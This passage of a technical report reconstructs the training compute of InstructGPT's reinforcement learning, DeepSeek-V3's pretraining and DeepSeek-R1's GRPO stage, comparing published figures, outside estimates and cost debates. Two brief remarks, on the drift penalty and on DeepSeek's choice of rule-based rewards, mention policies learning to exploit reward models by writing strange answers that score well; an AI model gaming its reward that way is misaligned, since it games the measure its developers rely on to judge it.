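|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 175 billion | Writes answers and learns from them | 2 + 6 |
| Reference model | 175 billion | Shows how far the policy has drifted | 2 |
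| Reward model | 6 billion | Scores each answer | 2 |
| Value model | 6 billion | Predicts the score and learns from its errors | 2 + 6 |

The value model is the critic, which OpenAI calls the value function. If an answer receives a higher reward than the value model predicted, PPO raises the probability of its tokens, and if the reward is lower, PPO lowers them. PPO also limits each change. Once a token's probability has moved 20% from what it was when the policy generated the answer, moving it further in the same direction does not improve the training objective.

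OpenAI penalises the policy for drifting from the reference model. For every token, it subtracts from the reward 0.02 times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. Without this penalty, the policy could learn to write strange answers that happen to score well.

Ouyang and colleagues kept the reward and value models at 6 billion parameters for every policy size. Larger reward models were unstable in training and would have required much more compute.

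### The published figures

Ouyang and colleagues give two compute figures for fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter model. The larger is for PPO-ptx, which combines PPO with training on pretraining text. "InstructGPT" normally means this version.

| Training | Petaflop/s-days | FLOP | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 pretraining | 3,640 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 4.2 × 10^20 | 0.13% |
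| Reinforcement learning with pretraining text | 60 | 5.2 × 10^21 | 1.6% |

The two fine-tuning figures add up to 1.8%, which agrees with the "less than 2%" in OpenAI's announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). But the sum isn't the compute used to train InstructGPT, because the 4.9 petaflop/s-days went into a baseline model that was trained on the demonstrations for 16 passes. Reinforcement learning started from a different model, trained for only two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in. Counting operations gives about 0.7 petaflop/s-days for that training.

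The figures also belong to the research models. The versions that customers used came from what OpenAI describes as a slightly different training method.

### Rebuilding the 60

Ouyang and colleagues don't itemise the 60 petaflop/s-days, but their appendix gives enough detail to reconstruct the figure. The policy generated 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts, or about eight per prompt. It trained on each answer once, and for every answer it also trained on eight examples from GPT-3's pretraining data.

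The policy can process at most 2,048 tokens at a time, a limit known as its context window. If every prompt and answer together fill the window, the answers come to 5.2 × 10^8 tokens and the pretraining examples to 4.2 × 10^9. The reconstruction applies the usual operation counts to each model:

| Operation | FLOP | Petaflop/s-days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the answers | 1.8 × 10^20 | 2.1 | 3.4% |
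| Run the reference model | 1.8 × 10^20 | 2.1 | 3.4% |
| Update the policy on the answers | 5.5 × 10^20 | 6.4 | 10.3% |
| Run the reward model | 0.06 × 10^20 | 0.07 | 0.1% |
| Run and update the value model | 0.25 × 10^20 | 0.3 | 0.5% |
| Train on pretraining examples | 43.9 × 10^20 | 50.9 | 82.3% |
| Total | 53.4 × 10^20 | 61.8 | 100% |

The total is 3% above the published figure. Reinforcement learning takes 11 petaflop/s-days of it, and next-token training takes 51.

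The close match doesn't show exactly which passes OpenAI counted, because other counts also come close to 60. Adding a separate pass to compute the old probabilities gives 64 petaflop/s-days, and counting only the policy's updates, on answers and pretraining examples, gives 57. The pretraining examples take roughly 80% to 90% of the compute in every version, because eight examples at 6 FLOP per parameter per token total 48, while the two large models together use only 10 on an answer.

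Using eight pretraining examples per answer was a compromise. With four, the model often got worse at predicting pretraining text. With 32, preliminary tests gave somewhat better human ratings, but training took a few times as long. The reconstruction gives 36 petaflop/s-days for four examples and 214 for 32. This setting alone can therefore change the published "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback) figure by a factor of six without changing how many answers the model learns from.

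OpenAI calls the mixed-in text "a small fraction" of GPT-3's original training data, and its 4.2 billion tokens are 1.4% of the original 300 billion. But they make up eight-ninths of the tokens the model trained on in this stage if the answers fill their windows, and a larger share if they don't.

### Full windows and real text

Because the reconstruction assumes full windows, it gives an upper bound for the passes it includes. The estimate is probably accurate for the pretraining examples, since GPT-3's training always filled the window, packing short documents together where necessary, but it is far too high for the answers.

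Customers' prompts averaged 166 tokens and OpenAI capped answers at about 1,000, so a typical prompt and answer fell well short of filling the window. Ouyang and colleagues don't give the average length of the policy's answers. The demonstrations that people wrote for customers' prompts averaged 88 tokens, but the policy's answers may well have been longer.

| Average answer | Prompt and answer, tokens | Reinforcement learning, petaflop/s-days | Total with pretraining examples | Share of pretraining examples |
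|---|---|---|---|---|
| As long as a demonstration | 254 | 1.4 | 52 | 97% |
| At the limit of 1,000 tokens | 1,166 | 6.2 | 57 | 89% |
| Full window | 2,048 | 11.0 | 62 | 82% |

So reinforcement learning in the narrow sense probably needed well under 10 petaflop/s-days. Why, then, does the full-window count come closest to 60? The figure for supervised fine-tuning suggests an answer. There the training set had 12,725 prompts with demonstrations, and the model went through them 16 times:

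16 × 12,725 × 2,048 × 6 × 174.6 × 10^9 ≈ 4.4 × 10^20 FLOP

That is 5.1 petaflop/s-days, again about 3% above the published number. A prompt and its demonstration averaged only about 450 tokens, and training on examples of that length would take 1.1 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI's 4.9 is therefore hard to explain unless each example is counted as a full window. Either OpenAI assumed full windows in its calculation, or its software padded short examples with filler tokens, in which case the chips did perform the extra operations. The same may apply to the 60 petaflop/s-days.

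The reported training time offers another check. Ouyang and colleagues say that mixing in eight pretraining examples per answer doubled the training time. The operation count rises by a factor of 5.6 for the 175-billion-parameter policy, but by only 1.9 for the smallest policy, which has 1.3 billion parameters. The increase is smaller there because the reward and value models still have 6 billion parameters each and account for most of the reinforcement learning operations. Many of the tests in that part of the appendix used the smallest policy, so the reported doubling may describe that policy.

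If reinforcement learning also took half the training time for the largest policy, it would have done so with less than a fifth of the operations, probably because generating text is slow. Splitting the 60 petaflop/s-days by training time would then wrongly assign 30 to each part.

### An outside estimate that missed the pretraining text

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the fine-tuning behind InstructGPT used compute equal to about 0.31% of GPT-3's pretraining compute. OpenAI's figures give nearly six times as much.

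Their estimate for supervised fine-tuning, 0.14% of GPT-3's training compute, agrees with the published 4.9 petaflop/s-days. The discrepancy with OpenAI's 60 petaflop/s-days comes from reinforcement learning, where they multiply 256,000 answers by 2,048 tokens and divide by GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens. The result, 0.17%, covers only one training pass over the answers. Multiplying it by nine to include the pretraining examples gives about 1.6%, in line with OpenAI's figure.

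Davidson and colleagues also estimate that training the reward model took 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP. This counts one sequence for each of 33,000 prompts, but every prompt came with four to nine answers, and the reward model had to process each of them. The total should therefore be four to nine times higher, or 0.1 to 0.3 petaflop/s-days, which is still tiny compared with the 60.

They conclude that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining. InstructGPT's fine-tuning exceeds 1% if the pretraining text is counted and is well below 1% otherwise. Both figures are consistent with their broader point that fine-tuning takes little compute, but anyone using 0.17% to predict the compute of a similar project would have budgeted about a tenth of what OpenAI used.

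### What the figures leave out

Neither published figure includes the compute used to train the reward model or to generate the answers that contractors ranked. Generating those answers took at most 2.5 petaflop/s-days, assuming that the largest model wrote all of them and that each filled the context window.

Trial runs matter more. Ouyang and colleagues tried five learning rates (the setting that controls how much each update changes the parameters) for supervised fine-tuning of the largest model, three for the model that reinforcement learning started from, and two for PPO, apparently both with and without pretraining text. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, to see whether these could replace data from OpenAI's customers. They did two runs on each collection, each using roughly a million examples or more.

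The reconstruction below assumes that every context window was full and every run was completed, so it probably overestimates the compute for the runs it lists.

| Runs of the 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, five runs | 25 |
| Starting models for reinforcement learning, three runs | 2 |
| PPO with pretraining text, two runs | 120 |
| PPO without pretraining text, two runs | 22 |
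| FLAN and T0 comparisons, four runs | 106 |
| Total | 275 |

These 16 runs used about 7.5% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining, more than four times as much as the final PPO-ptx run. The comparison with FLAN and T0 alone may have taken more compute than training InstructGPT. OpenAI saved a lot of compute by doing much of its tuning on the smallest policy, where a complete run takes about 0.8 petaflop/s-days.

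None of these numbers include human labour. The contractors wrote nearly 13,000 demonstrations for the training set and ranked answers to another 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI's researchers recruited and instructed them. Jan Leike, one of the two leads of the InstructGPT team, made a rough guess in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that developing InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. His guess includes labellers, researchers' time and software as well as compute. Development took about nine months, though Leike writes that reusing data and code later cut this to three.

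Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that, across the industry, data labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the compute for training leading models. They compare the revenue of labelling companies with the cost of the final training runs of selected models. The ratio is probably too high, because it leaves out the compute used for experiments and some of the revenue presumably came from work on other models. Still, it suggests that a FLOP count can miss a large part of the cost of a method that relies on human judgements.

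### Was alignment cheap?

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the cost of making a model more aligned, meaning closer to what its users intend, is "modest relative to pretraining". The breakdown supports this, and the feedback training itself used an even smaller share than the published 1.6%. Contractors rated the models trained without pretraining text about as highly as those trained with it, so the change they judged took at most 11 petaflop/s-days of reinforcement learning, or 0.3% of GPT-3's pretraining compute.

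The other 51 petaflop/s-days went towards recovering performance lost during PPO training. On SQuADv2, a test of answering questions about a passage, GPT-3 scored 64.3 without examples in the prompt. PPO alone lowered this to 43.7, and adding pretraining text raised it to 59.9. The score for translating French to English similarly fell from 38.9 to 24.2, then recovered to 34.3. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, the version with pretraining text scored higher than GPT-3.

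Ouyang and colleagues also tried to remedy the losses by strengthening the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which takes no extra compute. They raised the penalty to 100 times its usual strength on the smallest policy, but the losses remained. So the method seems to require the 51 petaflop/s-days, at least for a developer who wants a general-purpose model. It is reasonable to count them as alignment, but not to describe them as learning from human feedback.

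The most striking evidence that this training was worth its compute comes from a smaller model. Contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Pretraining the small model took 27.5 petaflop/s-days and fine-tuning it took about 0.8, for a total below 1% of what GPT-3 needed. Davidson and colleagues caution, though, that human preference is what this training optimises, and they found no gain on many standard language tests.

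OpenAI's decisions also suggest that fine-tuning cost much less than pretraining. After training GPT-3, its developers found that a bug had left test questions in the training data, but they judged retraining too expensive. The InstructGPT team, by contrast, could afford to fine-tune the largest model many times.

The 1.6% share depends partly on how much pretraining GPT-3 received. With the same 256,000 answers and eight pretraining examples for each, the share would be only about 0.17% for a model of GPT-3's size pretrained on ten times as many tokens. Many more answers, or much longer ones, would raise the share. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it, until reasoning models began to change this ratio in late 2024.

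## DeepSeek-V3: pretraining the base model for R1

DeepSeek released the language model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It was pretrained by next-token prediction, with no rollouts or rewards. The reinforcement learning that produced R1 started from V3's parameters, so a compute figure for R1 is hard to interpret without the figure for V3. V3's pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and one per cent of that is about six times what OpenAI reported for InstructGPT's entire reinforcement learning stage.

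DeepSeek also published the model's structure, the number of training tokens, the chips, the hours and the measured speed. These details are enough to estimate the compute by both methods and compare the results.

### Counting the operations

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token. Most of the parameters belong to the experts, as Epoch AI shows from the published configuration file. Of V3's layers, 58 contain experts. Each of these has 256 experts to choose from, plus a shared one that every token uses. An expert consists of three tables of 2,048 × 7,168 parameters:

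58 × 256 × 3 × 2,048 × 7,168 ≈ 654 billion

Each token uses eight of the 256 experts in each layer, which total 20.4 billion parameters across the model, and nearly all of the 17 billion parameters outside those 256 experts. The sum is close to the 37 billion parameters per token that DeepSeek reports, so outsiders can check that figure.

DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

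That is 38,000 petaflop/s-days, about ten times GPT-3's pretraining and about ten times the reconstruction for AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run.

The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token leaves out attention. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's own paper on the hardware, estimates that training took about 250 × 10^9 FLOP per token for texts of 4,096 tokens, compared with 222 × 10^9 under the rule. At the higher rate, pretraining took about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 13% more than the rule gives.

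Speed measurements by Zhao and colleagues confirm that attention explains the difference. Each chip processed about 1,540 tokens per second. They report this as 432 TFLOP/s if the count includes comparisons between every pair of tokens, and 385 TFLOP/s if it includes only comparisons with earlier tokens, the only ones needed. Dividing the gap of 47 TFLOP/s by the tokens processed per second gives about 30 × 10^9 FLOP per token. The needed and unneeded comparisons take about the same amount of compute, so attention uses roughly 30 of the 250 × 10^9 FLOP per token and the parameters use the other 220.

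Attention therefore adds about 14% to the compute used by the parameters. The formula for a standard transformer, text length / (12 × width), gives only 5% at V3's width.

Neither total seems to include a small module that DeepSeek trained along with V3 to predict one token further ahead. The module has one layer, compared with 61 in the main model, so including it would probably raise either total by no more than a few per cent.

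### One speed, several utilisation figures

The cluster had 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made to comply with US export rules. DeepSeek reports 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or 2.664 million for the whole of pretraining. Dividing the operation count by the hours gives the average speed of a chip:

3.29 × 10^24 / (2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600) ≈ 343 × 10^12 FLOP/s

Utilisation depends on which peak this speed is compared with. NVIDIA sells the H100 in a PCIe version, which plugs into an ordinary server slot, and a faster SXM version, which sits on a special board. The peaks below are Tübingen ML Cloud's figures for the H100, without sparsity.

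| Peak | TFLOP/s | Utilisation, parameters only | Utilisation with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8, SXM version | 1,979 | 17% | 19% |
| FP8, PCIe version | 1,513 | 23% | 25% |
| BF16, SXM version | 989 | 35% | 39% |

In January 2025, Epoch AI estimated that training ran at 23% of the chips' peak FP8 speed, assuming DeepSeek had PCIe chips. Zhao and colleagues later wrote that the chips are the SXM version, which has a higher peak speed, so 17% is the better FP8 figure. Their own figure of 38.9% is relative to the BF16 peak and includes attention. It agrees with the last entry in the table.

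V3's training ran most of its matrix multiplications in FP8 and kept more sensitive operations in higher-precision formats, so neither the FP8 peak nor the BF16 peak fits perfectly when estimating compute from GPU-hours. A commenter in *Artemium's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, assumed 40% utilisation of an FP8 peak of 1,400 TFLOP/s. Over 2.8 million GPU-hours, that comes to 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about 70% above the operation count. Using the correct FP8 peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s would raise the estimate further, to 8.0 × 10^24. The commonly used 40% figure comes from runs in 16-bit formats, and applying it to the BF16 peak gives 4.0 × 10^24, which is closer to the operation count.

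### Traffic between the experts

Why did the chips reach less than a fifth of their FP8 peak? Much of the answer is that V3's experts are spread over many chips, so nearly every token has to travel at every layer. Epoch AI estimates the traffic. A token at this point is a list of 7,168 numbers of two bytes each, and a copy has to reach eight experts in each of 58 layers:

2 bytes × 8 × 7,168 × 58 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 10^20 bytes

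Sending all of this data over the network between servers, at 50 gigabytes per second per chip, would take 11 days, and that counts only the trip to the experts in the forward pass. Epoch AI reckons that with the return trip and the backward pass, communication alone could easily have taken longer than the 55-day run.

To reduce the traffic, DeepSeek sent each token to experts on at most four servers, according to Zhao and colleagues. Only one copy goes to each server, and the faster links inside the server pass it on to the right chips. DeepSeek also sends the outgoing numbers in FP8, which halves their size, though the results come back in BF16.

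With these measures, Epoch AI's method gives at most 2.8 days for sending tokens to the experts and 5.6 days for returning the results. If the backward pass takes as long, the total is about 17 days. This total is a reconstruction that assumes the full bandwidth of 50 gigabytes per second. At the 40 gigabytes per second that Zhao and colleagues treat as achievable, it would be 21 days.

The chips can do arithmetic during most of these transfers, but up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip handle communication instead of the model's calculations. Different chips also hold different layers, so some sit idle at the start and end of a training step while they wait for others. Zhao and colleagues measured 2.1 seconds of this idle time in a 19.9-second step.

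The chip's FP8 circuits add up products with limited precision, so DeepSeek's software repeatedly moves partial results to other circuits for rescaling. Because of this overhead, FP8 doubles the chip's peak speed but not the speed of training.

### Are the reported hours credible?

When R1 drew worldwide attention in January 2025, many people suspected DeepSeek of understating V3's training cost. Epoch AI finds this implausible. Training a model with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The reported GPU hours are, if anything, high for that much computation, so Epoch AI instead questions why the run was so expensive.

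At peak BF16 speed, the operations would take at least 0.92 million GPU-hours, and DeepSeek reported nearly three times that. If it had used ten times the reported hours, its chips would have run at 3.5% of the BF16 peak, which would be very poor for a team that has published much of its optimised training software.

The token count is the weak point because nobody can determine it from the finished model. If DeepSeek had trained on 30 trillion tokens but reported only half of them, and half of the hours, the calculated utilisation would be the same. Epoch AI replies that 14.8 trillion tokens is in line with other models of this scale.

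V3's test scores also raised doubts about its reported compute, since it clearly outperformed Meta's Llama 3 70B, which took about twice as much. Epoch AI attributes this to improvements in the model's design, and possibly in its data. That seems a better explanation than unreported compute, though it is harder to verify than the arithmetic behind the compute estimate.

A smaller doubt is whether the reported chip-hours include time lost to crashes and restarts. Zhao and colleagues measured 272.8 billion tokens per day on 2,048 chips, or about 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens. Multiplying that rate by the 14.8 trillion training tokens gives 2,664,000 chip-hours, exactly the published total. DeepSeek may therefore have calculated the total from the cluster's normal speed instead of reading it from a log, in which case it excludes the lost time. If V3's run lost 23% of its time, as Reflection's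 Beam did, it occupied the cluster for about 3.5 million chip-hours. That is 30% more than reported, a much smaller gap than the sceptics suspected.

Much of the disbelief came from a comparison with Llama 3.1 405B. When V3 appeared, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Meta's model had taken 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many, to train on about the same number of tokens. Nearly all of this gap exists because DeepSeek designed a model that needs less arithmetic per token. The Llama model uses all its parameters for every token, which takes 2,448 × 10^9 FLOP according to Zhao and colleagues, ten times V3's figure. DeepSeek also got slightly more out of each chip, averaging 386 TFLOP/s, while the Llama figure implies about 330 for Meta's chips.

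### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek priced the chip-hours at an assumed rental rate of $2 each.

| Stage | H800 hours | Share | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | 95.6% | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | 4.3% | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | 0.2% | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | 100% | $5.576 million |

Post-training, which turned V3 into a chat model, would have taken the full cluster about two and a half hours. R1 was trained from the base model, so it didn't go through that stage.

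Willison took the total to mean that a developer could now train a model near the frontier for less than $6 million. That is right for a developer who already has DeepSeek's design, data and working software. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* quotes DeepSeek's own caveat that the figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial runs. Much of the public discussion left out this caveat.

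In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the research firm SemiAnalysis call the figure wrong as a training cost and compare it to quoting one part from a product's bill of materials as the price of the whole. They are confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. They put its total investment in servers at about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million for running them. They also estimate that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, which it shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it.

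The hardware part of their objection is the weaker of the two, because a rental price already includes a share of the cost of buying and running the chips. At $30,000 each, which Interconnects gives as the market price of an H100, 2,048 chips cost $61 million. If they last four years, the 57 days of V3's training use up about $2.4 million of their value. That leaves a believable $3.2 million of the $5.6 million for servers, networking, electricity and the owner's profit. DeepSeek also used its other chips for trading, research and serving customers, so it would make no sense to charge all of them to V3.

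The objection about research is correct. Patel and colleagues point out that a team spent several months developing V3's compressed form of attention. DeepSeek also had to test its FP8 method, and Zhao and colleagues report trials on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before the final run. The table excludes the hours spent on this work and on training R1-Lite, an earlier reasoning model that generated some of V3's training text.

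Interconnects, which falls between the two camps, considers the final run's hours very useful for measuring efficiency but calls it deceptive to present their rental price as the model's cost. It guesses that pretraining experiments took two to four times the compute of the reported run. For comparison, it mentions that the developers of another model, Tülu 3, fine-tuned about 1,000 versions to arrive at one method.

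| What the figure includes | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| V3's official training | $5.6 million | DeepSeek's hours at $2 |
| Official training and pretraining experiments | $17–28 million | Reconstruction from Interconnects' guess, at $2 an hour |
| A year of DeepSeek's operations | Around $500 million | Interconnects |
| All servers | About $1.6 billion | Patel and colleagues |

These figures don't contradict one another. The top row is based on published hours and supported by the operation count, while the others are outsiders' guesses. The top row is also the one that matches the scope of the figure for R1's reinforcement learning, if that figure covers only the final runs.

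### The share of research compute in final runs

Better evidence on research spending became available in January 2026, when MiniMax and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of training the models the companies released.

| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share in final runs |
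|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu matched each spending period with models released one quarter later, since a developer pays for training before the release. They converted each model's FLOP into chip-hours and then into dollars. For pretraining, they assumed H800 chips at 15% to 35% utilisation and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They drew 50,000 random combinations from such ranges to see how much the results could vary.

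The conversion can be checked against V3 because DeepSeek published its GPU-hours. Using the middle of both ranges and Denain and Wu's FP8 peak of 1,513 TFLOP/s, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP converts to $5.6 million, close to DeepSeek's pretraining figure of $5.3 million. The match is partly luck, because that peak is for the PCIe version of the GPU. The SXM peak would give $4.3 million, about 20% below DeepSeek's figure.

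The shares are less certain than they look in the table. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. This reduced share is a lower bound because the research spending still includes work on Hailuo. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers rented compute but not hardware it owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

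Denain and Wu also looked for evidence that companies behind the frontier can skip experiments by learning from the leaders. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. Three companies are too few to settle the question or to give much guidance on where DeepSeek would fall. If V3's $5.6 million were between 9.6% and 22.6% of the compute spending behind it, that spending would have been $25 million to $58 million. The lower end overlaps with the range from Interconnects' guess.

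DeepSeek's actual spending in 2024 is still unknown. *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* (黄, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites The Information as reporting that DeepSeek spent about 1.2 billion yuan (roughly $170 million) on AI infrastructure in 2025 and about 11 billion yuan in the first seven months of 2026. These sums include chips and rented servers for every purpose, so they don't show how much went to research. DeepSeek is preparing to go public, according to *DeepSeek IPO looms as it chases a $71bn valuation* (Dina, 2026), and its prospectus might give that breakdown. If the accounts reach back to 2024, the year DeepSeek trained V3, researchers could repeat Denain and Wu's calculation for that year.

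## DeepSeek-R1: the reinforcement learning stage

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 with a paper that explained the training method but gave neither the number of answers per update nor the chip-hours. Epoch AI inferred the missing numbers from DeepSeek's earlier work and estimated that the main reinforcement learning run took 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, close to a fifth of the compute used to pretrain V3. DeepSeek published these numbers in September, and recalculating with them gives about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI's January estimate was therefore about 43 times too high, but its accompanying cost estimate of $1 million was only three to five times too high.

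### Grading each answer against its group

DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO. For each question, the policy writes a group of 16 answers. Every answer gets a reward, and training compares that reward with those of the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers to a maths problem are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the other 12 receive 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely.

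PPO would compare each answer with the prediction of a critic. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the revised version of DeepSeek's paper, gives two reasons for not using one. A critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. The prediction is also difficult when the reasoning is long, because the model may later retract what it wrote at the start. In a test on maths problems with a smaller model, PPO at its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO and came close only after careful tuning. By the usual operation counts, a critic of V3's size would raise the recount below by two thirds.

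Short programs, rather than a second neural network, compute the reward for reasoning questions. They compare the final answer with the known one or run the model's code against test cases. A further reward encourages the model to put its reasoning between the right markers. DeepSeek avoided reward models for this work because the policy tends to learn to exploit them in long training runs, and retraining them takes compute.

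### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by applying GRPO to V3's base model, with no demonstrations. Its score on AIME 2024, a competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 in four further stages.

| Stage | Training | AIME 2024 score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
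| Cold start | Fine-tune V3's base model on thousands of cleaned-up R1-Zero answers | 59.0% |
| First reinforcement learning stage | GRPO, with an added reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% |
| Second fine-tuning | Fine-tune V3's base model again, on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% |
| Second reinforcement learning stage | GRPO for 1,700 steps, with reward models for general questions in the last 400 | 79.8% |

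About 600,000 of the 800,000 examples are reasoning answers. To produce them, DeepSeek sampled several answers per question from the model trained in the first reinforcement learning stage and kept only the correct ones. The second fine-tuning then started over from V3's base model, so R1-Zero and R1's first reinforcement learning stage contributed training examples to the final model but no parameter changes.

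On a strict reading, R1's own reinforcement learning was the last 1,700 steps. At 512 answers per step, R1 generated about 870,000 answers, a sixth as many as R1-Zero. DeepSeek's cost figures include R1-Zero, which makes sense because the cold-start data was based on R1-Zero's answers. As in AlphaGo Zero's self-play, most of the compute went into producing examples.

### The January estimate

Epoch AI estimated the compute for R1-Zero by multiplying the number of updates, questions per update, answers per question and tokens per answer. It took the number of updates and the average tokens per answer from graphs in DeepSeek's paper. The paper didn't state the other two numbers, so Epoch took them from earlier DeepSeek work.

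| Input | Estimate, January 2025 | Disclosure, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per update | 1,024 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Answers in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |

With an average of 4,000 tokens per answer and 37 billion active parameters, the estimate is

524 × 10^6 × 4,000 × 37 × 10^9 × 8 ≈ 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP,

which Epoch AI gives as 6.1 × 10^23. The 8 consists of 4 for the backward pass and 4 for generating a token, twice the usual 2 to allow for V3's attention.

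Epoch AI named the batch size as the biggest source of uncertainty in its estimate. It assumed 1,024 questions per batch and thought 512 was also quite plausible, which would have halved the result. The actual number was 32. Epoch AI also overestimated the number of answers per question by a factor of four. Together, these two errors make a factor of 128, which falls to about 98 because there were more updates than Epoch AI had assumed.

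Different uses of the term "batch size" may explain part of the discrepancy. DeepSeek reports a batch size of 512 answers for R1-Zero, 16 for each of 32 questions. If the batch size of 1,024 in the earlier work was also a number of answers, 8,000 updates would produce 8.2 million answers, and the rest of the January calculation would give 9.7 × 10^21 FLOP, which is within a third of the recount.

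### What DeepSeek disclosed

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published the new settings in *Nature* on 17 September 2025, in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek clarified technical details in response to reviewers' comments. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* paper also lists the chip-hours, priced at an assumed $2 each.

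| Work | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek used 512 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and for about 80 hours to train R1. Multiplying chips by hours gives 101,376 chip-hours for R1-Zero and 40,960 for R1, so the table agrees with the text.

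One detail could easily mislead an estimator. The policy writes 8,192 answers in one round, and the software then splits them into 16 batches of 512 and makes one update with each. The run therefore had 650 rounds of writing and 10,400 updates:

650 × 8,192 = 10,400 × 512 ≈ 5.3 million answers

Multiplying 8,192 by 10,400 would give 85 million answers, 16 times the actual number. The policy was trained on each answer once, as Epoch AI had assumed.

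### Recounting the operations

DeepSeek plots the average length of R1-Zero's answers over training. Epoch AI read an average of 4,000 tokens from the January version of the curve, which covers about 8,000 updates, with answers reaching about 8,000 tokens by the end. At update 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the limit on an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and the average length jumped. If the average over the remaining 2,200 updates was between 8,000 and 20,000 tokens, the average for the whole run was between about 4,800 and 7,400. The reconstruction uses 6,000, for a total of 3.2 × 10^10 tokens.

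| Operation | FLOP per active parameter per token | FLOP | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the answers | 4 | 4.7 × 10^21 | 33% |
| Run the reference model | 2 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 17% |
| Update the policy | 6 | 7.1 × 10^21 | 50% |
| Total | 12 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 100% |

The total is about 160 petaflop/s-days. That is at least 15 times what InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used, not counting the pretraining text, but a fifth of the published figure for OpenAI Five.

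The count uses 12 FLOP instead of Epoch AI's 8 because it adds the reference model and a separate forward pass for the update. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, separate parts of the software generate the answers, run the reference model on them and compute the updates, so no pass reuses another's computation.

Doubling the arithmetic for generation is an approximation. It is accurate for a token preceded by about 5,000 others, but the average token in a 6,000-token answer is preceded by only 3,000. Answer lengths vary a lot, though, and the longest answers account for a disproportionate share of both the tokens and the attention computation.

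The count is a little low because it omits several operations. Attention in the reference model and the update would probably add 10% to 20%, and a separate pass for the old probabilities would add 17% if DeepSeek ran one. DeepSeek also sped up generation with V3's small extra module, which guesses a token ahead for the main model to check, and wrong guesses waste some operations. The questions add little, since maths problems average 122 tokens and logic problems about 420.

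With 4,000 tokens per answer and 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, the total would be 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP. With 7,400 tokens and 14 FLOP, it would be 2.0 × 10^22. The January figure is too high under any assumption about answer length, because even if every answer had run to its limit, R1-Zero would have generated 2.1 × 10^11 tokens, a tenth of the number used in that estimate.

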